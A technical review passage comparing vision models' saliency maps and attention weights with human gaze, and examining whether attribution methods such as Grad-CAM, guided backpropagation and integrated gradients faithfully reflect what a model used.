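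People and models handled hard displays differently. People usually took longer and made fewer errors when there was no target than when there was one. The models tended to default to one answer, which depended on the distractors. People were also better with targets near the centre of the screen, where each trial began, and worse with targets on the left. Target position hardly affected the models' errors.

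The most informative difference is in the effect of adding blue circles. With 128 items and the target present, a display of yellow circles and blue squares has 64 yellow circles to rule out, but only 42 when blue circles replace some of the items. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people ignore everything blue and check the shapes of the yellow items, while the models don't narrow the search this way. Under the V1 hypothesis, the human advantage could also arise because the cells responding to the target's colour would be less suppressed with fewer yellow neighbours. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

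The results may not hold for stronger models. Zhang and colleagues used lightweight models from one company, accessed in August 2025. In Wick's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were right 98% of the time when searching for a combination of colour and shape among 32 letters, though that is far fewer than 256 items. The human pattern of pop-out for a unique colour appears in all these studies. Every major theory of visual search predicts this pattern, so it gives little support to the V1 account in particular.

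### V1 predictions that models have yet to face

An ordinary vision model can't be tested on the V1 hypothesis's best-known prediction, that a bar shown to a different eye from its neighbours attracts gaze. The model receives a single image, which doesn't record which eye saw each bar. Giving it the two eyes' pictures separately wouldn't reproduce the experiment either, because the model could compare them directly, while the human viewers couldn't see the difference that drew their gaze.

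Most models also can't be tested against the equation that Zhaoping and Zhe derived. It predicts whole distributions of reaction times, and token counts are a poor substitute for those. Some of the searches depend on motion, which a still image can't show.

No one appears to have published a direct test of the V1 hypothesis against a modern model's saliency map. The nearest evidence comes from attention weights in vision transformers. In displays with one odd item, these weights were generally higher on the distractors or the background than on the odd item. This may be because attention often links similar patches, whereas in V1 similar items suppress each other. However, Pan, Philip and colleagues found in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* that in many of these models, early layers attend more to similar patches, while later layers attend increasingly to dissimilar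 ones.

Several of the hypothesis's other predictions can be tested with still images alone. For example, researchers could compute a model's saliency map for Zhaoping and May's two-texture display, with and without the added checkerboard of bars. If the border between the textures stood out equally well in both maps, the model would not be selecting locations by the maximum rule.

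## How closely do trained vision models match where people look?

Gaze predictors match people well because researchers train them on recorded fixations. Image classifiers and captioning models learn from labels or sentences instead. If their saliency maps still agree with where people look, the agreement may come from what the models learned or from how researchers made and scored the maps.

### Different maps of the same classifier

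*Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compared classifiers with people on only 25 pictures, but used six kinds of human map. Three came from new experiments in which people rated how recognisable small patches of a picture were, judged whether a dot on it had moved, or reproduced the dot's position from memory. The other three were fixation maps from an earlier study, in which people viewed the pictures freely, searched for a named object or looked for the most salient place. The fixation maps correlated 0.72 to 0.86 with each other but only 0.14 to 0.17 with the memory maps, so Langlois and colleagues also combined all six into a single map of what they had in common.

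Of the model maps, those from AlexNet, a simple classifier from 2012, matched the combined maps most closely, with a correlation of 0.71. The researchers made the AlexNet maps with a version of guided backpropagation, which resembles the input gradient but discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Across all the networks, maps of this type had an average correlation of 0.51. Attention masks built into a network averaged 0.38, and Grad-CAM and similar methods averaged 0.27.

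Grad-CAM maps of the same AlexNet agreed with the human maps much less than guided backpropagation maps did. Someone who tried only one method could have concluded that AlexNet relies on the same parts of a picture as people or on different parts, depending on the method. The researchers gave each kind of map the blur that suited it best, so blur doesn't explain the gap.

The maps then served as masks. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with only the parts a map marked as important left bright, and chose words to describe it. They did better when the map belonged to that picture than when it came from another one. This advantage was larger with AlexNet's guided-backpropagation maps than with its Grad-CAM maps. Classifiers also kept closer to their original answers when a picture was masked with its own human map rather than another picture's. The difference was smaller for fixation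 maps than for maps made from patch ratings.

Compared with a correlation, these experiments are stronger evidence that people and classifiers need some of the same regions. However, the control used a map from another picture, which can hide the object completely, so it was easier to beat than a centre map would have been.

In *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021) compared where people first look with the brightest point of Grad-CAM maps. They showed 45 people 420 pictures of common objects and animals, each to the left or right of where the person was looking. For each picture, they took the average gaze position in the first 150 milliseconds after the eyes reached it. Grad-CAM's grid was so coarse for one network that the brightest point could fall in only 16 places. The researchers therefore divided every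 picture into 16 blocks and checked whether the average gaze position and the brightest point lay in the same block.

For vNet, they did so in 17.1% of pictures, compared with 11.7% for ResNet18, a standard network, and 6.25% if blocks were chosen at random. In vNet, each layer's units cover a larger part of the picture than those in the layer before, as cells do along the brain's pathway for recognising objects. Van Dyck and colleagues take vNet's higher score as evidence that this design makes it more human-like.

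Centre bias is another possible explanation. Nearly all the average human fixations lay in the four centre blocks, so picking one of those four at random would match people close to 25% of the time, more often than either network did. vNet's brightest points were mostly near the centre, while ResNet18's were more often towards the edges.

### Changing the human task

Müller and colleagues kept the network and its Grad-CAM maps the same and varied how they collected the human maps. The network was a large classifier trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The 25 participants sorted 60 photographs into six categories three times. The first time, they simply pressed a key while a tracker recorded their gaze. The second time, they deliberately looked at the areas that mattered most for their decision. The third time, they outlined the most relevant area with the mouse.

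The researchers kept the brightest 5% of each map and measured how much of that area two maps shared. Two randomly placed areas of this size would overlap by 5% on average. The table shows the overlap with Grad-CAM.

| Photographs | Gaze while sorting | Deliberate gaze | Drawn outlines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lighthouses and windmills | 40% | 37% | 53% |
| Offices and dining rooms | 20% | 28% | 31% |
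| Deserts and wheat fields | 13% | 13% | 6% |

Agreement was highest where a single object defined the category. Even then, Grad-CAM tended to highlight the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill, while people looked at the top, which is more distinctive. People also looked at irrelevant objects, such as boats, that they left out of their outlines. Across all the photographs, human maps from different tasks overlapped by an average of 45% with each other and 27% with Grad-CAM maps.

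The linear correlation between whole maps was 0.24 to 0.33 for both kinds of gaze map and 0.52 to 0.55 for outlines, with no reliable difference between types of photograph. For deserts and wheat fields, the outlines had the lowest agreement by overlap but one of the highest by correlation. People often outlined large stretches of sand or grain, and their combined outlines covered about 60% of the average landscape. The 5% of such an area with the most votes is nearly arbitrary, but the area's broad shape can still correlate with a Grad-CAM map.

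Everyone did the tasks in the same order with the same photographs, so familiarity may have contributed to the differences. Still, for compact objects, outlines agreed with Grad-CAM more than gaze did on both scores. A developer who asks radiologists to outline the heart could therefore report higher agreement for the same classifier than one who tracks their gaze.

### Accuracy and agreement

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) found that, among the better classifiers, networks became less human-like as they became more accurate. They tested 84 networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They compared each network's input gradients with human maps from the ClickMe game, which record what people think matters, not where they look. They then divided each rank correlation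 by the human ceiling of 0.66, the agreement between random halves of the players.

DenseNet121 agreed most with people, reaching 38% of the ceiling, a correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, those with higher accuracy tended to agree less with people. ConvNext was the most accurate network in the study, classifying 85.8% of pictures correctly, but it reached only 22% of the ceiling. BagNet33 agreed with people about as much as ConvNext did, though its accuracy was 63%.

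Fel and colleagues also scored the average ClickMe map, which is brightest near the middle and is the same for every picture. Only 42 of the 84 networks beat it. For the other 42, the parts of a picture the network responded to predicted the players' choices no better than this fixed pattern did.

The model maps could be at fault, since the results of Langlois and colleagues show how much the method matters. In an experiment that used no model maps, Fel and colleagues showed 199 people pictures with between 1% and 100% of the important parts visible, as identified by the Clicktionary maps. People had 550 milliseconds to say whether the picture contained an animal. The researchers compared how accuracy rose for people and for networks as more of the picture appeared. Again, more accurate networks tended to resemble people less, so noisy gradients can't be the whole explanation.

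BagNet33 had the most human-like curve. It adds up evidence from small patches and can't combine them into an overall shape. So a network can evidently respond to missing parts much as people do without recognising objects the way people do.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extended the comparison to hundreds of networks, including some first trained on huge sets of internet pictures and captions. Agreement with ClickMe maps rose with accuracy up to a point, then fell sharply. The network at the peak had undergone adversarial training, which means it learned from pictures deliberately altered to fool it. By their estimate, it captured about half the variance in the human maps. Adversarial training also tends to make gradients less noisy, so part of this network's lead may come from a cleaner map.

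Recordings from monkeys show a similar reversal. Up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate networks better predicted how cells in the inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, responded to pictures. Above that level, more accurate networks predicted the responses less well. EVA-02, a 2023 network that was better than people at naming objects in ImageNet pictures, predicted the cells' responses about as well as a small network from 2019.

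Linsley and colleagues think the most accurate networks have found cues that people don't use, such as background textures. Fel and colleagues say some of these cues may be shortcuts in ImageNet, but that the networks may also have become better than people at the task. A low agreement score is compatible with either explanation, because it measures how much the maps differ, not whether the person or the network has the better evidence.

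### Training without labels

The networks in these comparisons mostly learned from labelled pictures. Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, tested whether labels affect agreement with gaze. They trained 36 transformers on the same 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, half with labels and half with DINO, a self-supervised method, which needs no labels. DINO feeds different crops of a picture to two copies of a network, called the student and the teacher. The student learns to give the same output for a small crop as the teacher gives for a large one.

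The human data came from 104 children and adults, half of them autistic, who watched a 77-second film of short clips. In each frame, Yamamoto and colleagues treated the brightest point of an attention head's map as its gaze. They measured the median distance between the head's gaze and each person's gaze over the whole film, then used these distances to calculate how far the head was from a typical viewer.

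The five best heads of each 12-layer DINO transformer were about as close to the typical viewer as non-autistic adults were. The best heads of transformers trained with labels were much further away, even further than the autistic adults. The architecture and the pictures were the same, so the difference must come from the training method.

A 12-layer transformer of this kind has 72 heads, though, and the researchers chose the ones that best matched human gaze on the same film they used for the comparison. They also tested the networks on 200 other clips that 63 adults had watched. The match held up for drama with human actors, but was worse for cartoons and worse still for nature films.

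An analysis of 144 heads from the layers that matched people best helps to explain this. Yamamoto and colleagues found three groups:

| Heads | What they mark | Similarity to human gaze |
|---:|---|---|
| 24 | Faces, especially the main character's | Highest |
| 92 | Whole people or animals, with sharp outlines | Intermediate |
| 28 | The background | Lowest |

By the study's measure, the face heads focused on faces 92% of the time, compared with 65% for non-autistic adults, and on mouths for well over twice as long as those adults did. In one clip of two boys talking, viewers' gaze switched between the boys four times in six seconds, while the heads mostly stayed on one of them. The network processes each frame separately, so it has no information about who is moving or speaking.

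The face heads also marked the odd item in five artificial displays, including ones with a unique colour or orientation. Three gaze predictors that had matched people well on the films failed to mark it. Earlier work had found that transformers' attention weights don't produce pop-out, but it used transformers trained with labels. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that the training method accounts for the difference. Five displays are too few to test the V1 hypothesis, but they show that these heads respond to more than faces.

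Such clearly distinct roles for attention heads may not be typical of self-supervised transformers. Nozawa (2026) reports in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* that individual heads in DINOv2, the successor to DINO, are often ambiguous or too similar to each other.

### Captioning models

Researchers can give a person and a vision-language model the same instruction, but early results were discouraging. In 2016 Abhishek Das and colleagues studied models that answer questions about pictures. Their participants saw a blurred picture and rubbed it with the mouse to sharpen the parts they needed to answer the question. According to Müller and colleagues, the people's maps agreed with each other more than with the models' maps, though not strongly. Ekta Sood and colleagues published a similar comparison using recorded gaze in 2021. Christian and colleagues list both among the studies in which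 attention weights matched people poorly.

Those studies compared models that differed in many ways at once. Christian and colleagues instead built four captioning models that differed only in their encoder and decoder. The encoder, either a convolutional network or a transformer, turns the picture into features for 196 patches. The decoder, either a transformer or an LSTM (an older type of network that carries a running summary of the words so far), writes the caption word by word. The model maps came from the decoder's attention weights. All four models learned from the same 414,000 or so captions, then from another 3,299 that said what someone in the picture was paying attention to.

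The human data came from 49 students who viewed 200 photographs, each showing at least one person. Of the students, 27 said what someone in the picture was paying attention to, and the other 22 described the whole scene. The table gives each map's agreement with gaze as a percentage of the human ceiling, before and after Christian and colleagues controlled for the centre map. It also includes two much larger ready-made vision-language models and some simple baselines.

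| Map | Someone's attention | Centre removed | Whole scene | Centre removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Convolutional encoder, LSTM decoder | 89% | 68% | 89% | 54% |
| Transformer encoder, LSTM decoder | 81% | 66% | 83% | 63% |
| Convolutional encoder, transformer decoder | 74% | 54% | 61% | 48% |
| Transformer encoder, transformer decoder | 57% | 52% | 48% | 36% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
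| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 54% | 66% | 32% |
| Centre map | 74% | −2% | 94% | −3% |
| Spectral residual | 68% | 60% | 77% | 72% |
| Edge strength | 67% | 53% | 80% | 66% |

All four captioning models still agreed with gaze after the control, but the LSTM decoders' lead shrank. With a convolutional encoder and whole-scene descriptions, the remaining difference between the decoders could be due to chance.

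Simple programs without any training also did well on whole-scene descriptions. GBVS was statistically tied with the best captioning model, though most of its score came from centre bias. Centre bias mattered much less for edge strength, which measures local contrast, and spectral residual, which marks parts of a picture with unusual fine structure. After the control for centre bias, both scored higher than all four captioning models. The comparison favoured these two programs, because the researchers used the best blur for their maps and left the captioning models' maps unblurred. Even so, untrained programs could match nearly all of the captioning models' agreement with human gaze on this task.

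Without the control, the best captioning model, with about 63 million parameters, seemed to match people about as well as Molmo, which has seven billion. Once the control was applied, Molmo was well ahead, especially on whole-scene descriptions. But Molmo's maps also followed edges more closely than any other model's, so its lead may not come from a better understanding of the scene.

### Flat maps with high scores

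The models with LSTM decoders had high scores but very flat maps. Christian and colleagues measured the spread of a map by its entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and converted it into an effective number of patches:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log 196}\sum_{i=1}^{196}a_i\log a_i,\qquad N=196^{H}$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the total weight on patch *i*. *N* ranges from 1, when all the weight is on one patch, to 196, when all patches have equal weight. People's fixation maps covered the equivalent of 18 patches when they judged someone's attention and 26 when they described the scene. For both LSTM models, *H* was about 0.999, which gives 195 patches and means that a typical patch's weight differs from the average by only about 10%. The transformer decoders were between people and the LSTM models, at 91 to 148 patches.

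Rank correlation doesn't penalise a map for being this flat. The LSTM decoders also led on five other scores, but four of those don't penalise flatness either. Christian and colleagues suggest that the scores may also be high because people have to explore a new picture to find out what is worth mentioning, and a diffuse map can cover some of those exploratory fixations. If so, the model's score is raised by matching fixations that may have contributed nothing to the person's answer.

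The maps also responded differently to the change of task. For the same picture, the LSTM models' maps for the two tasks had rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.77, while the two groups of people had a correlation of 0.66. Christian and colleagues conclude that the LSTM models adapted to the task less than people did. But the tasks had different viewers, and even group averages contain some personal noise, which lowers the human figure. If each person's map is a shared part plus independent noise, the two group averages have reliabilities of about 0.91 and 0.88. Correcting for this gives

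$$\frac{0.66}{\sqrt{0.91\times0.88}}\approx0.74$$

The LSTM models' maps may therefore have changed with the task about as much as people's did. The transformer decoders' maps changed far more than people's, with correlations of only 0.34 and 0.35 across tasks.

### A comparison with brain activity

Christian and colleagues also tested whether the models' attention weights could predict brain activity. They used existing fMRI recordings of eight people looking at up to 1,000 of the same pictures. For each point on the cortex, they fitted a regression to predict its response from an attention map's 196 weights.

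The models predicted the parietal cortex least well, although the researchers had expected the best predictions there, in a region often linked to attention. Edge strength predicted the early visual cortex better than the four captioning models did, but the models did better in later areas. None of the maps explained much. Spectral residual, the best predictor of the early visual cortex, explained 17.7% of the variance that any model could explain. The early visual cortex results have little bearing on the V1 hypothesis, because cells in V1 respond to edges whether or not the edges are salient.

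The models also ranked differently on predicting brain activity than they had on matching gaze. Convolutional encoders predicted brain activity better than transformer encoders. The type of decoder made no overall difference, but with a convolutional encoder, the transformer decoder predicted brain activity better than the LSTM, although the LSTM had matched gaze better. The brain recordings aren't directly comparable to the gaze data, though, because the people in the scanner kept their eyes on the centre of the picture and judged whether they had seen it before.

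### Asking a model where it would look

Researchers can also get a map from a vision-language model by asking for one. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it to point to the places they would examine in 4,887 scenes. The instruction was either to find a certain object or to remember the scene for a test. Ten people had viewed each scene under each instruction. The table gives the average correlations between Qwen's maps and people's.

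| Scene | Qwen's instruction | People searching | People memorising |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Object present | Search | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Object present | Memorise | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Object absent | Search | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Object absent | Memorise | 0.35 | 0.48 |

Qwen's and Gemma's maps both matched where people looked better when the model and the people had the same goal. Scenes without the target object are the better test. A model can match someone looking at a stop sign just by detecting the sign, but when a scene contains no bottle, people look where a bottle would usually be, and the model has to predict that location to match them.

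Zhang also subtracted each map for memorising from the corresponding map for searching. This removes much of what the two maps share, including centre bias, and leaves the effect of the goal. Qwen's difference maps correlated 0.53 with people's when the object was present and 0.31 when it was absent. The models listed places to search in an order that hardly matched the order in which people looked at them.

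These are among the highest agreement scores for models that haven't learned from gaze, but they measure something different from an attribution map. Naming the table as a likely place for a bottle shows that a model can predict where people look for bottles, but not that the table affected its decision about whether a bottle was there. When Zhang made maps from the attention weights inside the same two models, the maps changed with the goal in the same way but matched people less well.

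### What moves the score

These studies varied the model's architecture, its training objective, the method of making the map and, in transformers, the attention head. Langlois and colleagues estimated that the method of making the map accounted for 35.9% of the variation in agreement, the architecture for 25.3% and the set of training pictures for only 1.5%. The results of Yamamoto and colleagues show that the training objective can still matter a great deal.

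In the captioning experiment, the type of decoder explained 43% of the variation in agreement with gaze and the type of encoder 9%. Some of the decoder's effect is probably centre bias, because the LSTM models' maps correlated more strongly with the centre map than the transformer decoders' maps did. The transformer decoders were larger and deeper than the LSTM decoders, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Christian and colleagues also had to choose one of 32 heads for each transformer decoder, whereas an LSTM decoder has a single set of attention weights.

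The DINO transformers show most clearly how much the choice of head can matter. A researcher who picked one of the face heads would report that the network attends to much the same places as people do, while one who picked a background head from the same network would report that it attends little to what people look at. Changing the head or the map method changes the score but not the model or its outputs, unlike changing the architecture or the training objective, which produces a different model.

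## Does a model map show what the model used?

Langlois and colleagues found that two maps of the same network, AlexNet, agreed with people to very different degrees, so at most one of the maps can be a full account of what the network used. Yet the second step of the certifying argument assumes that the map is faithful, so that a bright heart on the map means the classifier's answer came from the heart.

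### Evidence that a map misses

Some methods go wrong even on a model with only two inputs, *a* and *b*. Suppose its output is

$$y=\min(1,\,a+b)$$

and both inputs are 1. Their sum is 2, well above the cap, so a slight change to either input leaves *y* at 1. The gradient is therefore zero for both. Removing one input, by setting it to 0, also changes nothing, because the other is enough to keep *y* at 1. But removing both takes *y* from 1 to 0. The output depends entirely on these two inputs, yet a gradient map and an occlusion map that covers one input at a time would both be blank.

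*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network to illustrate saturation, where the input contains more evidence than is needed to produce the output. An X-ray classifier might behave this way if either edge of an enlarged heart were enough for the diagnosis. A small grey square would cover only one edge at a time, so the occlusion map would be dark over the heart. A square large enough to cover both edges would reveal that the output depends on them.

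Another remedy is to compare the input with a reference, such as a black image. Integrated gradients, a widely used method, follows a straight path from the reference to the input. For each input value, it averages the gradient along the path and multiplies that average by the change in the value. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each value gets 0.5. DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues' method, gives the same result here. These results depend on the reference. If the path starts at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the output is 1 all the way and both values get 0.

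Integrated gradients can also miss an input when the model needs both. Shrikumar and colleagues discuss the function min(*a*, *b*), whose output is the smaller input. The table shows the values that three methods assign to *a* and *b*, in that order, for both functions, with zero as the reference.

| Method | min(1, *a* + *b*) at *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | min(*a*, *b*) at *a* = 3, *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
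| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Drop in output when one input is removed | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 2 |

When either of two inputs is enough for the model's output, removing them one at a time misses both, and when the model needs both, integrated gradients misses one. A dark area on a map is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored that area.

### Maps that barely depend on the model

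A map can also be bright in sensible places for reasons that have little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects its learning should change a lot. They randomized the weights of Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, in 17 stages, starting from the output, and computed new maps at each stage.

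Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the model's weights were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation and from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided-backpropagation map, barely changed even when every weight was random.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. When they kept the signs, which show whether a pixel raises or lowers the score, the maps lost their correlation with the original almost as soon as the scrambling began. But when they ignored the signs, the maps remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages. The method multiplies the gradient by the picture's values, so the picture can be seen in the map even when the gradient is noise. Grad-CAM's result was also less clear when measured by structural similarity, because its maps of the photographs stayed about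 as close to the original maps as those of the two methods that failed.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised these labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training pictures, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned what a zero looks like.

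Some of these maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the resemblance to the structure of convolutional networks. In a network with a single layer of small filters, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby filter responses are above zero. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map even if the filter is random.

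These results cast doubt on one of the highest agreement scores for an image classifier. Langlois and colleagues made AlexNet's best-matching maps with a version of guided backpropagation, a method that failed the scrambling test. People look at objects, and objects have edges, so part of the agreement may come from the picture alone. The picture can't explain all of it, because the scores differed between networks. But Adebayo and colleagues point out that a map can reflect a network's architecture without reflecting what the network has learned. Scrambling AlexNet and measuring its agreement again would show how much depends on training.

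Developers still use the scrambling test on new models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a transformer designed to produce its own maps. The maps changed substantially, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because the test can rule out a method but can't show that one is faithful. For example, a program that used the network's weights to generate a meaningless pattern of dots would also pass, since scrambling the weights would change the dots.

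### The dispute over attention weights

Natural language processing researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a network's output. The weights might seem safer evidence than attribution maps because the network uses them to compute that output.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. These networks read the text in both directions with an LSTM and give each word position an attention weight. They reasoned that if the weights explain the output, the weights should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the output.

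Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently match other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. On movie reviews, the weights had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with the gradient and 0.30 with the effect of deleting each word. On posts about hockey and baseball, the correlations were between 0.05 and 0.14. In one negative review, the weights highlighted the word "waste", but a different set of weights that highlighted "was" gave essentially the same prediction. Randomly shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

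Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. The network computes its attention weights using components trained together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text. Their result shows that the final layer can make much the same prediction with other weights, but not that a trained model would ever produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

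"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes several tests. The simplest is to retrain the model with every word given the same attention weight. On two of the six datasets, this hardly changed the F1 score, on which 1 is perfect. It fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. Learned attention weights added almost nothing on those datasets, so they can't settle whether attention explains a model's predictions. On hospital records of diabetes, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706. Retraining the diabetes model from a different random start also gave rather different weights for patients without the diagnosis, so those weights depended partly on chance.

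Another test passed the LSTM's weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On movie reviews, the network scored 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights. The LSTM's weights evidently contain information about which words matter.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also found complete models that predicted as well as the originals with quite different attention weights. In most cases those weights were poor guides for the simple network, which scored only 0.700 with them on movie reviews. But Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that their existence is a problem for anyone who treats attention as the one faithful account of a decision. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the weights in trained text classifiers and reached an intermediate position. Higher weights tended to have more effect on the output,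 but a ranking based on gradients often predicted the effects better.

The equal-weights test would be especially useful for the captioning models that Christian and colleagues compared with human gaze. Attention in the two models with LSTM decoders matched human gaze best, but it was almost uniform. If making it completely uniform left the captions just as good, the remaining pattern would match human gaze without improving the captions.

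Evidence from current vision-language models is also mixed. In *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026), Xi, Tian and colleagues replaced part of the learned attention weights with preset values such as random noise. The models did about as well or better on most datasets, so a heatmap of the original weights would be a poor guide to what their answers depended on.

For some questions, however, the location of a model's attention in the image can change its answer. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) examines questions that a model had answered correctly thanks to extra internal steps of visual reasoning. The experiment removed those steps and changed only where the model's attention was directed in the image as it answered. Directing attention to the relevant patches recovered 49% to 60% of these questions, so the location of attention accounted for only part of the benefit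 of the extra steps.

These experiments are more informative than inspecting a heatmap because they intervene on the model, but what they show depends on the intervention. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that blocking an attention path shows how the model behaves without it, not whether the model normally uses it. The paper tests normal use by also running the model on an altered input, swapping internal values from one run into the other, and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

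### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Perhaps a map with good mathematical properties would avoid these problems. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that two popular properties don't help. A method is complete if its attributions φ<sub>j</sub> add up to the difference between the model's output *f*(*x*) and its average output on the reference inputs *X*:

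$$\sum_j \phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}\,f(X)$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, the method gives each input the attribution it would have had on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, have both properties.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed within a certain range. From the attribution alone, the user has to decide between two possibilities, for instance that the output stays constant or that it moves. Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of deciding correctly under each possibility, in the worst case over all the models the user considers possible. For any complete and linear method and any decision rule,

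$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Tossing a coin already achieves 1.

Three models, each with a single feature, show why. The feature's reference value is 0 and its actual value is 1, and each model outputs 0 at the reference and 1 at the actual value. Between those points, the first model's output rises in a straight line, the second's reaches 1 halfway and stays there, and the third's climbs to 1.5 and then falls back to 1. Under completeness, the feature's attribution is 1 in all three models. But slightly lowering the feature from its actual value would lower the first model's output, leave the second's unchanged and raise the third's.

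The theorem has two main conditions. First, some reference inputs must lie outside the range of changes that interests the user, as a black image normally does. Second, the class of possible models must include functions made of straight pieces, like those in the example. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. The theorem doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear. For small enough changes, the plain gradient works, but complete and linear methods can still fail.

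A worst-case result may not apply to models produced by ordinary training. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict how the output would respond to changes in a feature. On tables of data, the gradient and two related methods sometimes did much better than guessing. On three sets of small images, every method, including the gradient, did about as well as guessing.

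This result counts against heatmaps, but the experiment tested only single pixels. People compare heatmaps with gaze by region, and a method that is useless for one pixel could still be informative about the heart as a whole. The theorem does extend to groups of features, but it doesn't cover Grad-CAM or occlusion maps, whose values need not add up to the change in output.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs instead. Suppose the output can't change faster than *L* per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of size ε within a range of length δ. A model whose output moves by ε must then show some effect over a stretch of about 2ε/*L*, which a random query hits with probability 2ε/(*L*δ). After *n* queries,

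$$\text{sensitivity}=1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and there are no false alarms. With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect the effect 92% of the time. The cost rises steeply with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%. That is a lot for a single image, but a developer who already suspects a particular object can simply edit it out.

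### Tests of faithfulness that disagree

Researchers also score the faithfulness of maps directly. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) analyse eight such scores and prove that three common ones can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Two of the three apply to the set of features *R* that an explanation highlights:

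$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(\text{only }R),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(\text{all but }R)$$

Here *s* is the model's score for its original answer. An explanation does well on sufficiency if the highlighted features alone keep *s* high, and on comprehensiveness if removing them makes *s* drop sharply. Infidelity is the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict how much *s* will change.

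Shanklin and colleagues build a model with four features and a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations and count the two highest-ranked features in each as highlighted. The best value in each column is in bold.

| Attributions | Highlighted features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
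|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does better on one measure. The attributions in the top row exactly predict the effect of removing any single feature, but the features they highlight are nearly useless on their own, giving a score of only 1.

The two scores differ even more for the saturated function described earlier. An explanation that highlights only *a* has perfect sufficiency, because *a* alone keeps the output at 1, but the worst possible comprehensiveness, because removing *a* doesn't change the output.

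Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and that highlighting a region doesn't make one. A map that highlights the heart could mean that the classifier would reach its diagnosis from the heart alone, or that it would not reach it without the heart. They therefore don't think any single score is the true measure of faithfulness. The intended use has to determine which claim to test. A developer who worries about a pacemaker lead, for example, needs to know whether the diagnosis depends on the lead.

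Their main case is a procedure from the bank Wells Fargo for telling loan applicants why they were refused. The procedure divides a joint effect among the factors that produce it. In one invented application, a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone, so each is assigned 2. Two independent factors add 3 and 2.5. A notice limited to two reasons would list the independent factors, although correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4.

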